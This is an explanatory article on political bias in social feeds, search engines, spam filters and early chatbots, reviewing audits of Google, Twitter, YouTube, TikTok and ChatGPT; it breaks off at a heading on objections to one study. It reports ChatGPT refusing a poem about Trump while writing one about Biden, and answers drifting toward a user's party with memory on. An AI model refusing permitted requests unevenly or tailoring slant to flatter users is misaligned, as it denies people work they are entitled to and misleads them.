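# Political bias in early AI systems and the attempts to measure and correct it

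## What does it mean to call an AI system politically biased?

Political bias in an AI system is a tendency to favour one political side in what the system shows, writes or declines to write. In the 2010s, researchers and politicians alleged such bias in social media feeds, search engines and video recommendations. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, much of the attention moved to chatbots, and most early tests found that they tended to take positions closer to the left than to the right. Studies of feeds and search engines found leans in both directions. In American work, which makes up most of the field, "left" usually means nearer to the Democrats and "right" nearer to the Republicans.

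### Why people worry about it

About half of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). It is less clear how many of them ask about politics. Pew Research Center's June report on the same survey (2026) found that about four in ten adults search for information with chatbots, but only 13% get news from them. Estimates of how many adults use chatbots for election information range from 8% to 40%, depending on how the pollster asks, as a Princeton group noted in the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). The polling firm Change Research surveyed 1,892 registered voters in May 2026 and found that 15% planned to seek political information from chatbots (*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 2026).

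These numbers matter mainly if slanted text changes what people think, which Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues tested in two experiments published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes one in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools. Some wrote alone. Others saw suggested phrases of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that the researchers had set up to favour testing, and could accept each phrase with the tab key. The rest read a list of the model's arguments before they started. People who saw the suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the model's side, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. The list had a weaker effect. About 30% of the people shown suggestions accepted none of the words,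 but their views shifted too.

The other experiment, with 1,097 people, used the newer GPT-4 and covered four topics, including the death penalty. The researchers recorded everyone's opinions weeks beforehand. Opinions again moved towards the suggestions, and telling people about the slant, before or after they wrote, made no difference. About three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

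Half a point is a large shift for one short essay. But the researchers deliberately built in the slant and measured only short-term effects, so the experiments don't show how a year of using a mildly slanted chatbot would affect people. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Science News that small shifts could still decide a close election: "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania."

### How a feed ranks posts and how a chatbot is made

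A ranking system puts items in order: posts in a feed, videos in a sidebar, pages in a list of search results. A typical feed starts by gathering some hundreds or thousands of candidate posts, from accounts the user follows and from accounts that similar users like. A model trained on past behaviour then estimates how likely this user is to like each post, reply to it, share it or hide it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results:

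score = w(like) × P(like) + w(reply) × P(reply) + w(share) × P(share) − w(hide) × P(hide)

The highest scores go to the top, subject to some further rules that remove spam or stop one account from filling the screen.

If a like counts 1, a reply counts 10 and nothing else counts, a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.2. A post with a 5% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply scores 0.35 and ranks higher, although it is half as likely to be liked. If posts from one party's supporters provoke more replies, the feed will favour that party, even if nobody at the company wrote any code about politics. Search engines also score and sort pages, using other factors such as how well a page matches the query and how many other sites link to it.

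A chatbot produces its own text, and politics can enter at more points. It is built on a language model, a system trained to predict text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer runs a very large body of text through the model and adjusts its internal numbers so that it assigns a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. The resulting model has no settled voice and can continue a socialist pamphlet as a socialist would or a conservative newspaper column as a conservative would.

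Post-training turns this into an assistant. People write example answers for the model to imitate. Raters then compare pairs of answers to the same request and mark the better one. Nobody can rate millions of answers by hand, so the developer uses those choices to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a score, r. In the standard method the scores relate to the raters' choices like this:

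P(a rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, a rater should be equally likely to prefer either one. If one scores a point higher, the chance that the rater prefers it is about 73%. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers more often. If the raters like a certain tone on immigration, or their written guidelines call for it, answers in that tone will score well and the chatbot will use it more.

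Developers also give the chatbot a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that it receives before the user's message, and they can rewrite this prompt in minutes without retraining the model. Products such as ChatGPT add web search and a memory of earlier conversations. The Algorithms+Elections Project points out that most tests skip these additions because researchers usually use code to send their questions to the model alone.

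### Five things that people call bias

Someone who calls a chatbot biased may mean any of five things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The most obvious kind of political bias is taking positions, as when a chatbot answers yes or no to a user who asks whether abortion should be legal. Agreement and disagreement are easy to count, which makes this kind of bias attractive to measure.

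An answer is one-sided if it gives only one side's arguments on a disputed question, whatever position it takes. A chatbot can decline to say how it would vote on a wealth tax and still list five reasons for the tax and none against. It can also present both sides fairly and then endorse one. Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project found slant but almost no position-taking in an audit, a test of a system from outside, just before the 2026 midterm elections. It had 160 people in five states put the same questions to their own ChatGPT accounts, with the memory feature on and off. Two language models from different companies then scored every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Only two of the 576 answers to requests for voting advice made an outright recommendation. With memory on, however, answers moved towards the user's own party, and the difference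 seemed to lie in what they emphasised. The average shift was tiny, a tenth of a standard deviation, but individual shifts could be much larger. One Michigan Democrat got an answer that scored 0 with memory off and −3 with memory on.

A chatbot is even-handed if it treats mirror-image requests from the left and right with equal depth, quality and willingness. Testing this requires comparing its responses to paired requests, such as one for a speech in favour of stricter gun laws and one for a speech in favour of looser gun laws. Each speech should be one-sided, because the user asked for that, so neither can show unequal treatment on its own. But if one is a stirring 600 words and the other is a weak 200 words with a disclaimer, the chatbot has not been even-handed.

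The extreme case is selective refusal, where a chatbot writes a joke about one party's leader but declines to write one about the other's. A developer can fix this by having the chatbot refuse everything political, which treats both sides alike but makes the chatbot useless for political questions. Widespread refusals may also do harm. *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, an essay from 2023, raised the possibility that a chatbot which tells millions of users that some topics are off limits will narrow the range of opinions people regard as acceptable. The essay still recommended that mainstream chatbots decline to give opinions on most political questions, which is compatible with this concern because a chatbot can withhold its opinion and still explain the dispute.

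Factual errors count as political bias only when they favour one side. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites a *Washington Post* investigation from October 2026 as evidence that chatbots sometimes invent electoral races or misidentify candidates. Such mistakes can mislead voters without hurting one party more than the other. But an answer that takes no position and gives both sides equal space can still help whoever is campaigning on crime if it quotes a murder rate twice the true one.

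OpenAI and Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, each grade their models on a working definition that combines several of these. Fewer of them apply to a feed or a search engine. A ranking system writes no arguments and states no opinions, so its bias has to lie in which posts or pages it shows people and whether it ranks comparable material from left and right alike.

### What a lean is measured from

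An answer leans left relative to a reference point, which might be the average voter, the positions of the parties, the consensus of experts or equal treatment of both sides.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the death penalty for murder should exist. The chatbot says no, because courts sometimes convict innocent people, nobody has shown that executions deter murder better than long prison terms, and a life sentence protects the public just as well. It adds that supporters think the worst murderers deserve to die. Is that answer biased to the left?

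American public opinion is an imprecise baseline for judging whether an AI system is biased on the death penalty. A system that opposed the death penalty would clearly be biased by the July 2026 survey in Pew Research Center's *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder* (2026), which found 66% in favour and 32% against. It would be only just biased by Gallup's poll three months later. Jones (2026), in *U.S. Death Penalty Support Drops Below Majority Level*, put support at 49%, the first reading under half since 1971, and opposition at 45%. Events may explain some of the gap, since Gallup started polling the day after a failed execution in Tennessee, according to Miller (2026) in *American death penalty support lowest in 55 years after botched execution*. Survey method may also explain some of it. When Pew Research Center ran telephone and online surveys at nearly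 the same time in 2019 and 2020, support was 9 to 13 points lower by telephone.

Comparing the chatbot's answer with the parties' positions gives a different and less consistent result. Scanlon (2024) reported in *Democrats omit call to abolish the federal death penalty* that the Democratic platforms of 2016 and 2020 called for abolition but the 2024 platform did not. The same answer would therefore have matched official Democratic policy in 2020 and gone beyond it in 2024. Polls of Democratic voters also differ. Pew Research Center found 51% in favour of the death penalty and 48% against, while Gallup found only 28% in favour. The answer is far from the Republican position by all of these measures, since 84% of Republicans support the death penalty in one poll and 73% in the other, and the Trump administration is trying to widen its use.

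How moderate the chatbot's answer looks depends on which countries' opinion it is compared with. Britain abolished capital punishment decades ago, yet YouGov found 50% of Britons in favour of bringing it back for some crimes and 45% against, much the same division as in Gallup's American poll. In Japan the answer would put the chatbot in a small minority. In a government survey there in autumn 2024, summarised in *Survey Finds Strong Public Support for Capital Punishment in Japan*, 83.1% called the death penalty unavoidable and 16.5% wanted to abolish it. In a wider sample the answer is an ordinary opinion. *Attitudes towards the death penalty* (McCarthy and Brunton-Smith, 2022) used surveys of 135,000 people in 81 countries, not all of them democracies, and about half of the respondents chose "never justifiable", the lowest point on a ten-point scale.

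Equal treatment requires an answer to present both sides equally well, whichever view the majority holds. The answer fails this standard because it gives three arguments against the death penalty and only one short sentence for it. The reverse imbalance would also fail, even though that answer would agree with two-thirds of Pew's respondents. An answer that set out both cases in full without taking a side would pass, although it would match the opinion of neither side.

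The claim about deterrence is a claim of fact, so the sensible reference point for that one sentence is different again, namely the research on deterrence. The parties still disagree about it, with 55% of Republicans and 25% of Democrats telling Pew Research Center that the death penalty deters serious crime. Where research strongly favours one view, a chatbot that gave both views equal weight to avoid controversy would create false balance, so accuracy and balance can conflict within a single answer.

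## Did feeds, search engines and recommendation systems lean left?

Some of these systems leaned left and others leaned right, and researchers studying YouTube reached opposite conclusions. Much of the disagreement comes from what the studies used as a reference point. Nobody knows what a politically neutral feed would contain, so each study had to compare the real one with something else, such as a feed in date order, the mix of articles publishers wrote, or an equal split between left and right.

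### Facebook's Trending Topics

From 2014, Facebook showed some users a short list of news subjects called Trending Topics. On 9 May 2016, the technology site Gizmodo reported that workers had kept conservative stories off the list. An anonymous former worker said that colleagues "routinely suppressed news stories of interest to conservative readers" and "artificially" added other stories, according to Fortune's *Facebook ‘Trending’ Topics Bias Report Sparks Social Media Fury* (2016).

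People played a larger part in the list than Facebook had disclosed. Software identified popular subjects. Editors then accepted or rejected each one, wrote a description and could give it an "importance level" based on how prominently ten major news outlets were covering it. John Thune, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, demanded an explanation the day after Gizmodo's report.

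Facebook investigated itself and replied within two weeks. It reviewed 3,000 decisions and found that editors accepted liberal and conservative topics at "virtually identical" rates, according to eWeek's *Facebook to Thune* (2016). In *Response to Chairman John Thune's letter on Trending Topics*, the company's general counsel, Colin Stretch (2016), wrote that Facebook could not substantiate any of the specific allegations but could not rule out isolated misconduct or unintentional bias.

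Equal acceptance rates don't rule out a lean in the final list, because the software's suggestions may themselves be unbalanced. If the software proposes 100 liberal topics and 50 conservative ones, and editors accept 80% of each, the list ends up with 80 liberal topics and 40 conservative ones. Facebook supplemented the software's suggestions with feeds from a chosen set of news sites, and that choice affected what the editors saw. Until July 2015, editors also had to reject a topic unless one of the first 12 posts about it came from a news organisation, a primary source or a verified account. The Hill's *Facebook: Trending feature may have favored mainstream media* reported Facebook's admission that this rule may have held back stories that major outlets weren't covering. Even a fair editor might have had to reject a story that started on small conservative sites.

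Facebook stopped using its lists of outlets. In August 2016 it also dropped the written descriptions and laid off 26 contract editors and curators, leaving engineers to oversee the software, according to Lichterman (2016). Some staff stayed to check that topics concerned real news and not everyday subjects, such as #lunch, the example given in Facebook's *Search FYI*. But within days the top story was a false article claiming that Fox News had fired its presenter Megyn Kelly for backing Hillary Clinton, according to NDTV's *Three Days After Removing Human Editors, Facebook Is Already Trending Fake News*. The feature was a rather small product, accounting for less than 1.5% of clicks to news publishers, according to Morris (2018), in *Facebook Kills ‘Trending’ Topics, Will Test ‘Breaking News’ Label*. Facebook closed it in 2018.

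### Google Search

To test a search engine for a lean, researchers need a political score for each website. Robertson, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search*, built one from the links that registered Democrats and Republicans shared on Twitter. If r is the proportion of Republicans who shared a site and d is the proportion of Democrats, then:

score = (r − d) / (r + d)

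Scores run from −1, for a site that only Democrats share, to +1, for a site that only Republicans share. The New York Times scores −0.26 and Fox News +0.61, which means that a Republican was about four times as likely as a Democrat to share Fox. Because the score describes a site's audience, a weather report in the New York Times counts as slightly left-leaning, and a site at zero may still slant its coverage.

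The widest gap was in Top Stories, the box of news links that Google puts near the top of many results pages. In *Search as News Curator*, Trielli and Diakopoulos (2019) tracked 188 searches about current events over a month in late 2017. They ran each search every minute for 24 hours in a browser with no history, and scored each site's political leaning by who shared it on Facebook. Left-leaning sites received 62.4% of the appearances in the box, right-leaning sites received 11.3%, and sites without a score received the other 26.3%.

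Part of this lean may reflect the fact that left-leaning sites publish more. Trielli and Diakopoulos looked up the same searches in GDELT, a database of online news, and found 2.2 articles from left-leaning sites for every one from a right-leaning site, compared with 3.2 in Google's box. This suggests that Google enlarged an existing imbalance, but the enlargement is uncertain because 84% of the GDELT articles came from sites without a score, compared with 32% of those in Google's box. Diakopoulos wrote in Columbia Journalism Review's *Audit suggests Google favors a small number of major outlets* (2019) that the study could not determine why some sources dominate.

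AllSides, a company that rates the slant of news outlets, has repeatedly examined Google News, a separate page of headlines. Left-leaning outlets made up 65% of what it found there in 2018, 61% in 2022 and 73% in 2025, according to AllSides' *Google News*. These percentages don't show whether Google picked left-leaning articles over equally good ones from the right.

The Economist's *Google rewards reputable reporting, not left-wing politics* came closer to testing that. Its journalists searched for 31 terms for every day of 2018, from a politically centrist part of Kansas, and collected 175,000 links from Google's news tab. They then predicted each site's share of the links from how much it had written on the subject, how large its audience was and how accurate it seemed to be. They judged accuracy by fact-checkers' ratings, Pulitzer prizes and a poll about which outlets Americans trust.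 Left-leaning sites did no better than predicted, and Fox News did better. Individual searches did lean, though. The New York Times got more links than expected for "Trump", and Fox News got far more than expected for "crime". The Economist attributed this to Google boosting articles that are already spreading widely, which come from the left on some subjects and from the right on others.

Whether this shows that Google is unbiased depends on the accuracy ratings. If they are fair, a search engine that prefers reliable sites will rightly show fewer partisan ones. The Economist acknowledged that if fact-checkers and Pulitzer juries favour the left, the prediction already includes the bias it was meant to detect. Google News also favoured original reporting and outlets with large staffs, which put right-wing commentary sites at a disadvantage, according to The Conversation's *Google News serves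 conservatives and liberals similar results, but favors mainstream media*. In that study, five outlets, all commonly seen as centre-left, received 49% of the recommendations.

In the 2018 audit, results near the bottom of the page leaned further left than results near the top, so the average page moved to the right when the researchers gave more weight to the top results, which people click most. Stanford News (2019) reported that another group examined searches for political candidates and found mostly centrist sources, with a small addition from the centre-left, and no bias for either party.

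All these studies used sets of results that researchers had chosen or scored, but what people read also depends on what they type and click. For *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) had volunteers install a browser extension that recorded their results during the 2018 and 2020 elections. On the −1 to +1 scale, the news that Google showed to strong Republicans in 2020 was only 0.037 further right than the news it showed to strong Democrats. The gap was 0.096 for the results people clicked and 0.134 for all the news sites they visited. Differences in what people searched for, and in characteristics such as age, largely explained the small gap in what Google showed them. This is good evidence that Google was not tailoring news to each party, but it doesn't settle whether everybody's results leaned the same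 way.

### Twitter's home timeline

Twitter had a much better reference point than Google's auditors. When it introduced a ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users on the old one, which showed posts from the accounts they followed in reverse date order. Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, most of them Twitter employees, compared this group with a sample of users who had the ranked feed. Their measure was:

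amplification = (share of ranked-feed users reached / share of date-order users reached) − 1

If a party's posts reach 3% of people on the date-order feed and 6% of people on the ranked feed, its amplification is 100%.

The researchers applied this to 3,634 accounts of legislators in seven countries, between April and August 2020. Legislators were easy to label because they belong to parties, which an expert survey had already placed from left to right. Ranking increased the reach of every major party, but in six countries it helped the main party of the right more than the main party of the left. In Canada the Liberals gained 43% and the Conservatives 167%. In Britain Labour gained 112% and the Conservatives 176%. In Germany there was no significant difference. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones.

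The researchers found no such gap when they compared individual politicians. Amplification varied enormously from one politician to another, but party membership did not predict it. Both results can be true because a party's reach counts each person once. Suppose a party has two politicians who each reach 10 people in date order and 20 through ranking, an amplification of 100%. If their audiences never overlap, the party's reach goes from 20 to 40, which is also 100%. But if they reach the same 10 people in date order and separate groups of 20 through ranking, the party's reach goes from 10 to 40, a gain of 300%. The party figures therefore don't show that Twitter promoted a typical conservative politician over a typical left-wing one.

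The results for American news were also less clear. Huszár and colleagues grouped links by the slant of the outlet, using ratings from AllSides and, separately, from Ad Fontes Media. With the AllSides ratings, ranking favoured the partisan right only slightly over the partisan left. With the Ad Fontes ratings, the partisan left gained noticeably less than other groups, and the remaining differences were small. The two organisations disagree mainly about left-wing outlets.

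Because people were randomly assigned, the two groups should follow much the same mix of accounts, so a difference in taste can't explain the difference in reach. But random assignment doesn't show what in the ranking produced that difference. One possible cause is that ranked feeds promote posts that make people angry. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, users rated posts on a scale from far left to far right. Compared with a date-order feed, Twitter's ranking picked posts that were more partisan in either direction and more hostile to the other side, by about a quarter of a standard deviation on both measures. A change in politicians' posting habits could therefore reverse the lean without any change to the code.

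### YouTube

Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues at New York University Abu Dhabi made the best-known case for a left lean in a recommendation system in *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (2023). They set up 360 automated accounts and sorted them into six groups: Far Left, Left, Center, Anti-Woke, Right and Far Right. Each account watched 30 videos that matched its group, then 30 from one of the six groups, and then whatever YouTube put at the top of its home page. The researchers took the labels from earlier studies that had classified political channels.

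YouTube's recommendations shifted much more easily from right to left than from left to right. After an account had watched 30 Far Left videos, it took 29 Far Right ones for Far Right recommendations to take over, but only two videos were needed in the other direction. Accounts that started on the Left never switched to the Right within 30 videos, while those that started on the Right switched to the Left after one. YouTube generally pulled accounts towards the centre, but more strongly from the Far Right than from the Far Left.

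Ibrahim and colleagues checked two explanations other than political bias. The supply of videos did not account for the pattern, since the Far Right class had more videos and more views than the Far Left. To check for misinformation, they compared video titles and transcripts with 17,689 headlines that fact-checkers had rated false. Matches were extremely rare in every class. This rules out the possibility that YouTube produced the pattern by demoting videos that repeated those particular claims. But YouTube could demote channels for other reasons, such as past rule violations or hateful content, which the headline comparison would not detect.

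Another problem is that the Left class included late-night talk shows, so watching "Left" videos led largely to recommendations for entertainment and comedy. An account that goes from conservative commentary to a talk-show clip counts as moving left, though YouTube may just be recommending popular television. The left lean in new accounts' recommendations is also based on few videos. News and politics made up 3% of those recommendations, or roughly 160 out of 5,440, and of these, 42% were Left and 6% were Right.

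Studies with other designs produced different results. Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* describes a study of real users that found recommendations pulled people slightly to the right on average. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022) used 100,000 automated accounts, far more than Ibrahim and colleagues, and found that YouTube mostly recommended videos that matched an account's politics. Some of these effects were stronger for accounts on the right. The published version, *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, reported that channels the researchers classed as problematic, such as conspiracy channels, never made up more than 2.5% of recommendations, but that up to 40% of the very right-wing accounts encountered at least one.

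Automated accounts are easy to control but, unlike the people they imitate, have no preferences. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) used this difference to separate the effect of recommendations from users' choices. It compared real users with bots that began with the same viewing and then followed YouTube's recommendations. On average, the bots ended up with less partisan material than the people did, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *The YouTube Algorithm Isn't Radicalizing People*. Much of the partisan viewing on YouTube therefore reflects what people choose, and measuring the algorithm's effect by what they watch would wrongly attribute those choices to it.

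### Spam filters

Email filters also affect what people see, and here researchers could label messages by the sender's party. For *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms During US Election 2020* (2022), Hassan Iqbal and colleagues at North Carolina State University signed up about a hundred new email accounts to the mailing lists of presidential and congressional candidates. Gmail sent 68% of the Republican messages to spam and 8% of the Democratic ones. Outlook and Yahoo leaned the other way. Outlook sent 96% of Democratic messages and 75% of Republican ones to spam, and Yahoo's spam rate was 14 percentage points higher for Democratic messages.

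Republican committees cited the Gmail figure in a complaint to the Federal Election Commission, arguing that Google had in effect made an illegal donation to the Democrats. The commission dismissed the complaint in January 2023, accepting that Google ran the filter for commercial reasons. The Republican National Committee also sued Google, and a federal judge in California dismissed that case in August 2023 because the committee had not plausibly shown bad faith. He dismissed a revised version in 2024.

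The gap in Gmail was real and very large, but it came from accounts with no history of marking messages as spam or not spam. Muhammad Shahzad, one of the researchers, told *The Washington Post* that results changed dramatically once the marking began. Filters also react to complaints, and a campaign that emails people who never signed up will attract more of them. The study had no data on those complaints, so it couldn't determine whether a filter disfavoured Republicans or penalised Republican mailing practices. Under either explanation, Gmail was not typical, since the other two filters in the study leaned right.

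### TikTok and X since 2024

The more recent audits of social media mostly found leans to the right. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), by the group that ran the YouTube study, reported on 323 experiments conducted before the election with automated accounts in Texas, New York and Georgia. The researchers trained each account on videos favouring one party, then recorded what TikTok recommended and used language models to label the videos from their transcripts. They found that Republican accounts received about 12% more material from their own side than Democratic accounts did, and that Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more from the opposing side. Differences in likes, views and shares did not explain the gap. Much of the gap consisted of attacks on the other party, so "Republican content" here includes anti-Democratic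 videos.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and renamed it X the following year. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2025), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, used automated accounts to record X's recommendations during the 2024 campaign and found that new accounts, which had no history, got a feed that leaned right. New accounts are a useful test because users' choices have barely begun to affect what they see. But the result doesn't show whether X's system favored conservatives or favored popular accounts, many of which were conservative at the time.

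*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) examined data from before the platform's name change and tried to separate these possibilities. The algorithm did make right-leaning accounts more visible, but their politics explained this less well than whether they posted agitating material or received attention from the platform's owner. An owner's attention is hardly politically neutral, since it can favour one side even if party plays no part in the ranking code.

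Only one of these studies of X, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (*Nature*, 2026), changed what ordinary users saw and then measured their opinions. In 2023 Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to X's ranked feed or its date-order feed for seven weeks. People who moved from date order to ranking became more conservative on several current issues, including the criminal investigations of Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine, but their party loyalties did not change. Moving from ranking to date order had no comparable effect, perhaps because people kept following the conservative activists whom the ranked feed had introduced to them. Turning off a ranking system may therefore not undo its effect on opinion.

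### Is "leaned left" a fair summary?

Feeds, search engines and recommendation systems did not lean left as a group. Google's news results did when measured against an equal split between left and right, and so did Gmail's treatment of new accounts in 2020. The best evidence on Twitter points to a lean to the right, as do the later audits of X and TikTok. The evidence on YouTube remains disputed.

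These leans are enough to show bias if bias means unequal exposure. To show unequal treatment of comparable material, researchers also need to know whether two equally reliable articles, or two equally provocative posts, would have fared differently because of their politics. The Economist tried to test this for Google and found no general lean, while Ibrahim and colleagues tried to test it for YouTube and still found one. For most other systems, researchers could not match the material that closely, and the companies that were able to do it rarely published the results.

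## What did the first tests of language models find?

Most tests of chatbots between late 2022 and early 2024 placed their answers left of centre. Tests of models before post-training gave mixed results. Researchers could question a language model directly, which nobody can do with a feed. Most used multiple-choice questions written for people, and the results depended heavily on how they asked.

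### Word embeddings and GPT-2

The earliest evidence comes from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of a few hundred numbers. A program computes these numbers from a large body of text, giving similar numbers to words that appear in similar contexts. Many larger language systems used embeddings as a component.

By 2019 researchers had often examined embeddings for bias about gender and race. David Rozado, of Otago Polytechnic in New Zealand, found 28 papers on bias in embeddings, none of them about politics. He filled the gap himself. Rozado (2020), in *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models*, treated each list of numbers as an arrow in space. He added up the arrows for words that denote liberals and subtracted the arrows for words that denote conservatives. The result, a, is an axis that runs from conservative to liberal, and any other word w has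 a position on it:

position of w = (w · a) / |a|

A higher value puts the word nearer to the liberal end. Rozado then took 3,623 words that a standard list labels as positive or negative, and checked where they fell. Positive words tended towards the liberal end and negative words towards the conservative end in all seven embeddings he tested, which came from different sources, including Wikipedia, Google News and Twitter. Sixteen other word lists gave similar results, with a mild to moderate association. The conservative end was associated with words such as "intolerant" and "uncompassionate", and the liberal end with "generous" and "broad-minded".

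Part of this may have little to do with politics, since "liberal" can also mean "generous" or "broad-minded". An embedding's associations matter only through the software that uses it, because the embedding itself doesn't produce text or political positions.

Embeddings readily pick up the politics of their source text. In *Studying Political Bias via Word Embeddings*, Gordon, Babaeianjelodar and Matthews (2020) built separate embeddings from the tweets of Republican and Democratic politicians. The words closest to "immigrant" included "aliens", "arrested" and "murder" in the Republican embedding, and "refugees" and "undocumented" in the Democratic one. This shows how each party talks, but doesn't reveal a political lean in any general-purpose system.

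GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, could write whole passages. In *Mitigating Political Bias in Language Models Through Reinforced Calibration*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021) gave it the openings of sentences to continue. When an opening mentioned marijuana, GPT-2 wrote that it should be legal. When an opening introduced a Republican called Amy and turned to her vote, GPT-2 named Hillary Clinton as her choice.

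Those were chosen examples. For a systematic measure, Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on news articles from ten liberal and conservative outlets, and used it to score GPT-2's passages from 0 (liberal) to 1 (conservative). They then calculated how far the scores for one topic differed from the scores for all topics together. The distance was 4.27 for immigration and only 0.66 for health care, so the slant of the text clearly depended on the subject. But a distance has no direction, as Liu and colleagues acknowledged. Their other measure compared prompts that mentioned a liberal affiliation with prompts that mentioned a conservative one:

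direct bias = | distance for liberal prompts − distance for conservative prompts |

The vertical bars remove the sign, so this number can't show a direction either. The only evidence that GPT-2 leaned left overall, rather than left on some topics and right on others, is therefore a few examples.

### The first months of ChatGPT

Rozado began giving ChatGPT political quizzes soon after its release on 30 November 2022. At first he thought OpenAI was correcting a political lean, because on two of the four quizzes he gave it, the answers moved towards the centre between the original version and the version of 15 December. "I appreciate the system striving for neutrality," he wrote at the time, according to the technology site The Decoder.

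Rozado changed his mind in January, after giving ChatGPT a larger set of 15 tests. Fourteen placed its answers on the left, and the other, the Nolan Test, placed them in the centre (Rozado, 2023). When he asked about its politics, ChatGPT often answered that it was neutral. It declined some questions on one test, so he used the answers it had given in December for that test. He typed the questions in by hand, often with an instruction to choose one of the listed options, and could not repeat each test many times.

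In the same month, Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte, of the Technical University of Munich and the University of Hamburg, described ChatGPT's orientation as "pro-environmental, left-libertarian". "Libertarian" here means preferring personal freedom to authority on social questions such as drugs and sexual morality. It doesn't mean support for a small state and low taxes, as it often does in American politics.

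The example that drew the most attention on social media came in February 2023, when a Twitter user claimed that ChatGPT would write a poem about Joe Biden but refused to write one about Donald Trump. Brookings' *The politics of AI* reported that its researchers got the same result in mid-April, but that ChatGPT wrote the Trump poem when they tried again in early May. This was a plain case of selective refusal, but it doesn't show how ChatGPT handled other pairs of requests that differed only in their political side.

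The Brookings researchers then gave ChatGPT pairs of opposite statements, each in a new conversation, and told it to reply only "Support" or "Not support" based on facts. It supported the statement that undocumented immigrants benefit American society and rejected the opposite. It was just as consistent in supporting abortion rights, single-payer health care, higher taxes on high incomes and a ban on semi-automatic weapons.

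On other subjects it rejected both statements. For example, it did not support the claim that "stand your ground" gun laws benefit society, or the claim that they don't. A test that used only one of these statements would have recorded a left-wing answer to the first or a right-wing answer to the second, and could not have detected that the model rejected both. The instruction was also odd, because facts alone can't settle whether abortion should be a right. A model that has to reply anyway must either make a value judgement or reject both statements.

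### Asking ChatGPT to answer as a partisan

The most widely reported early study, *More human than human* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues, 2023), used the 62 statements of the Political Compass, an online quiz about economic and social questions. To avoid depending on the quiz's definition of the centre, the researchers used the model's portrayal of the two parties as their reference point. They asked the model to respond to each statement as itself, as an average Democrat and as an average Republican. If its own answers resembled its Democratic answers more than its Republican ones, they would conclude that it favoured the Democrats.

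A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. To deal with this, Motoki and colleagues ran the questionnaire 100 times, with the statements in a new random order each time. They coded the answers from 0 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree) and averaged them for each statement, using repeated resampling to make the averages more reliable. Then they fitted a line through the 62 pairs of averages:

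own answer = β₀ + β₁ × partisan answer + error

Once both sets of answers are on a standard scale, β₁ is the correlation between them. A value of 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly across the statements, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are exact opposites. The correlation with the Democratic answers was 0.96. The correlation with the Republican answers was −0.12, which was too weak to distinguish from zero.

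Averages for a few of the statements show where the result comes from:

| Statement, shortened | Own answer | As a Democrat | As a Republican |
|---|---|---|---|
| The death penalty should be an option | 0.77 | 0.74 | 1.80 |
| Abortion should be illegal unless the woman's life is at risk | 0.63 | 0.66 | 1.74 |
| Companies need environmental regulation | 2.14 | 2.48 | 1.34 |
| Freer markets make freer people | 1.62 | 1.26 | 2.31 |
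| The rich pay too much tax | 0.98 | 1.50 | 1.06 |

The model's own answers on abortion and the death penalty were almost identical to its Democratic answers. On markets, they fell between its Democratic and Republican answers. In the last row, the model had Republicans disagree more than Democrats with the claim that the rich pay too much tax. Real partisans would be unlikely to answer that way, so its portrayal of the parties was at least partly wrong.

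To check their results, Motoki and colleagues asked the model to answer as a radical Republican. The correlation with its own answers fell to −0.86, as expected if the model interpreted "radical" correctly. The figure for a radical Democrat was 0.94, nearly the same as for an average one, so the correlation by itself doesn't show how far left the model's own answers were. In Britain, the model's own answers correlated at 0.98 with those it gave as a Labour supporter, and in Brazil at 0.97 with those it gave as a supporter of the left-wing president Lula.

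They also tried questions with no political content, which ChatGPT wrote for them, and the Democratic and Republican answers both matched the model's own. This was meant to show that party labels alone did not produce the gap. But the check was easy to pass, because the questions asked about general human preferences, such as whether people prefer a comfortable bed or a hard floor, and Republicans and Democrats have no reason to answer those differently.

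In a further check, the model answered as a member of various professions. Its answers as a soldier were closer to those it gave as a Democrat than to those it gave as a Republican, although American soldiers and veterans lean Republican. Motoki and colleagues counted this as more evidence of bias towards the Democrats. It may equally mean that the model was poor at impersonation, which would also weaken the main comparison.

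### The objections to the study

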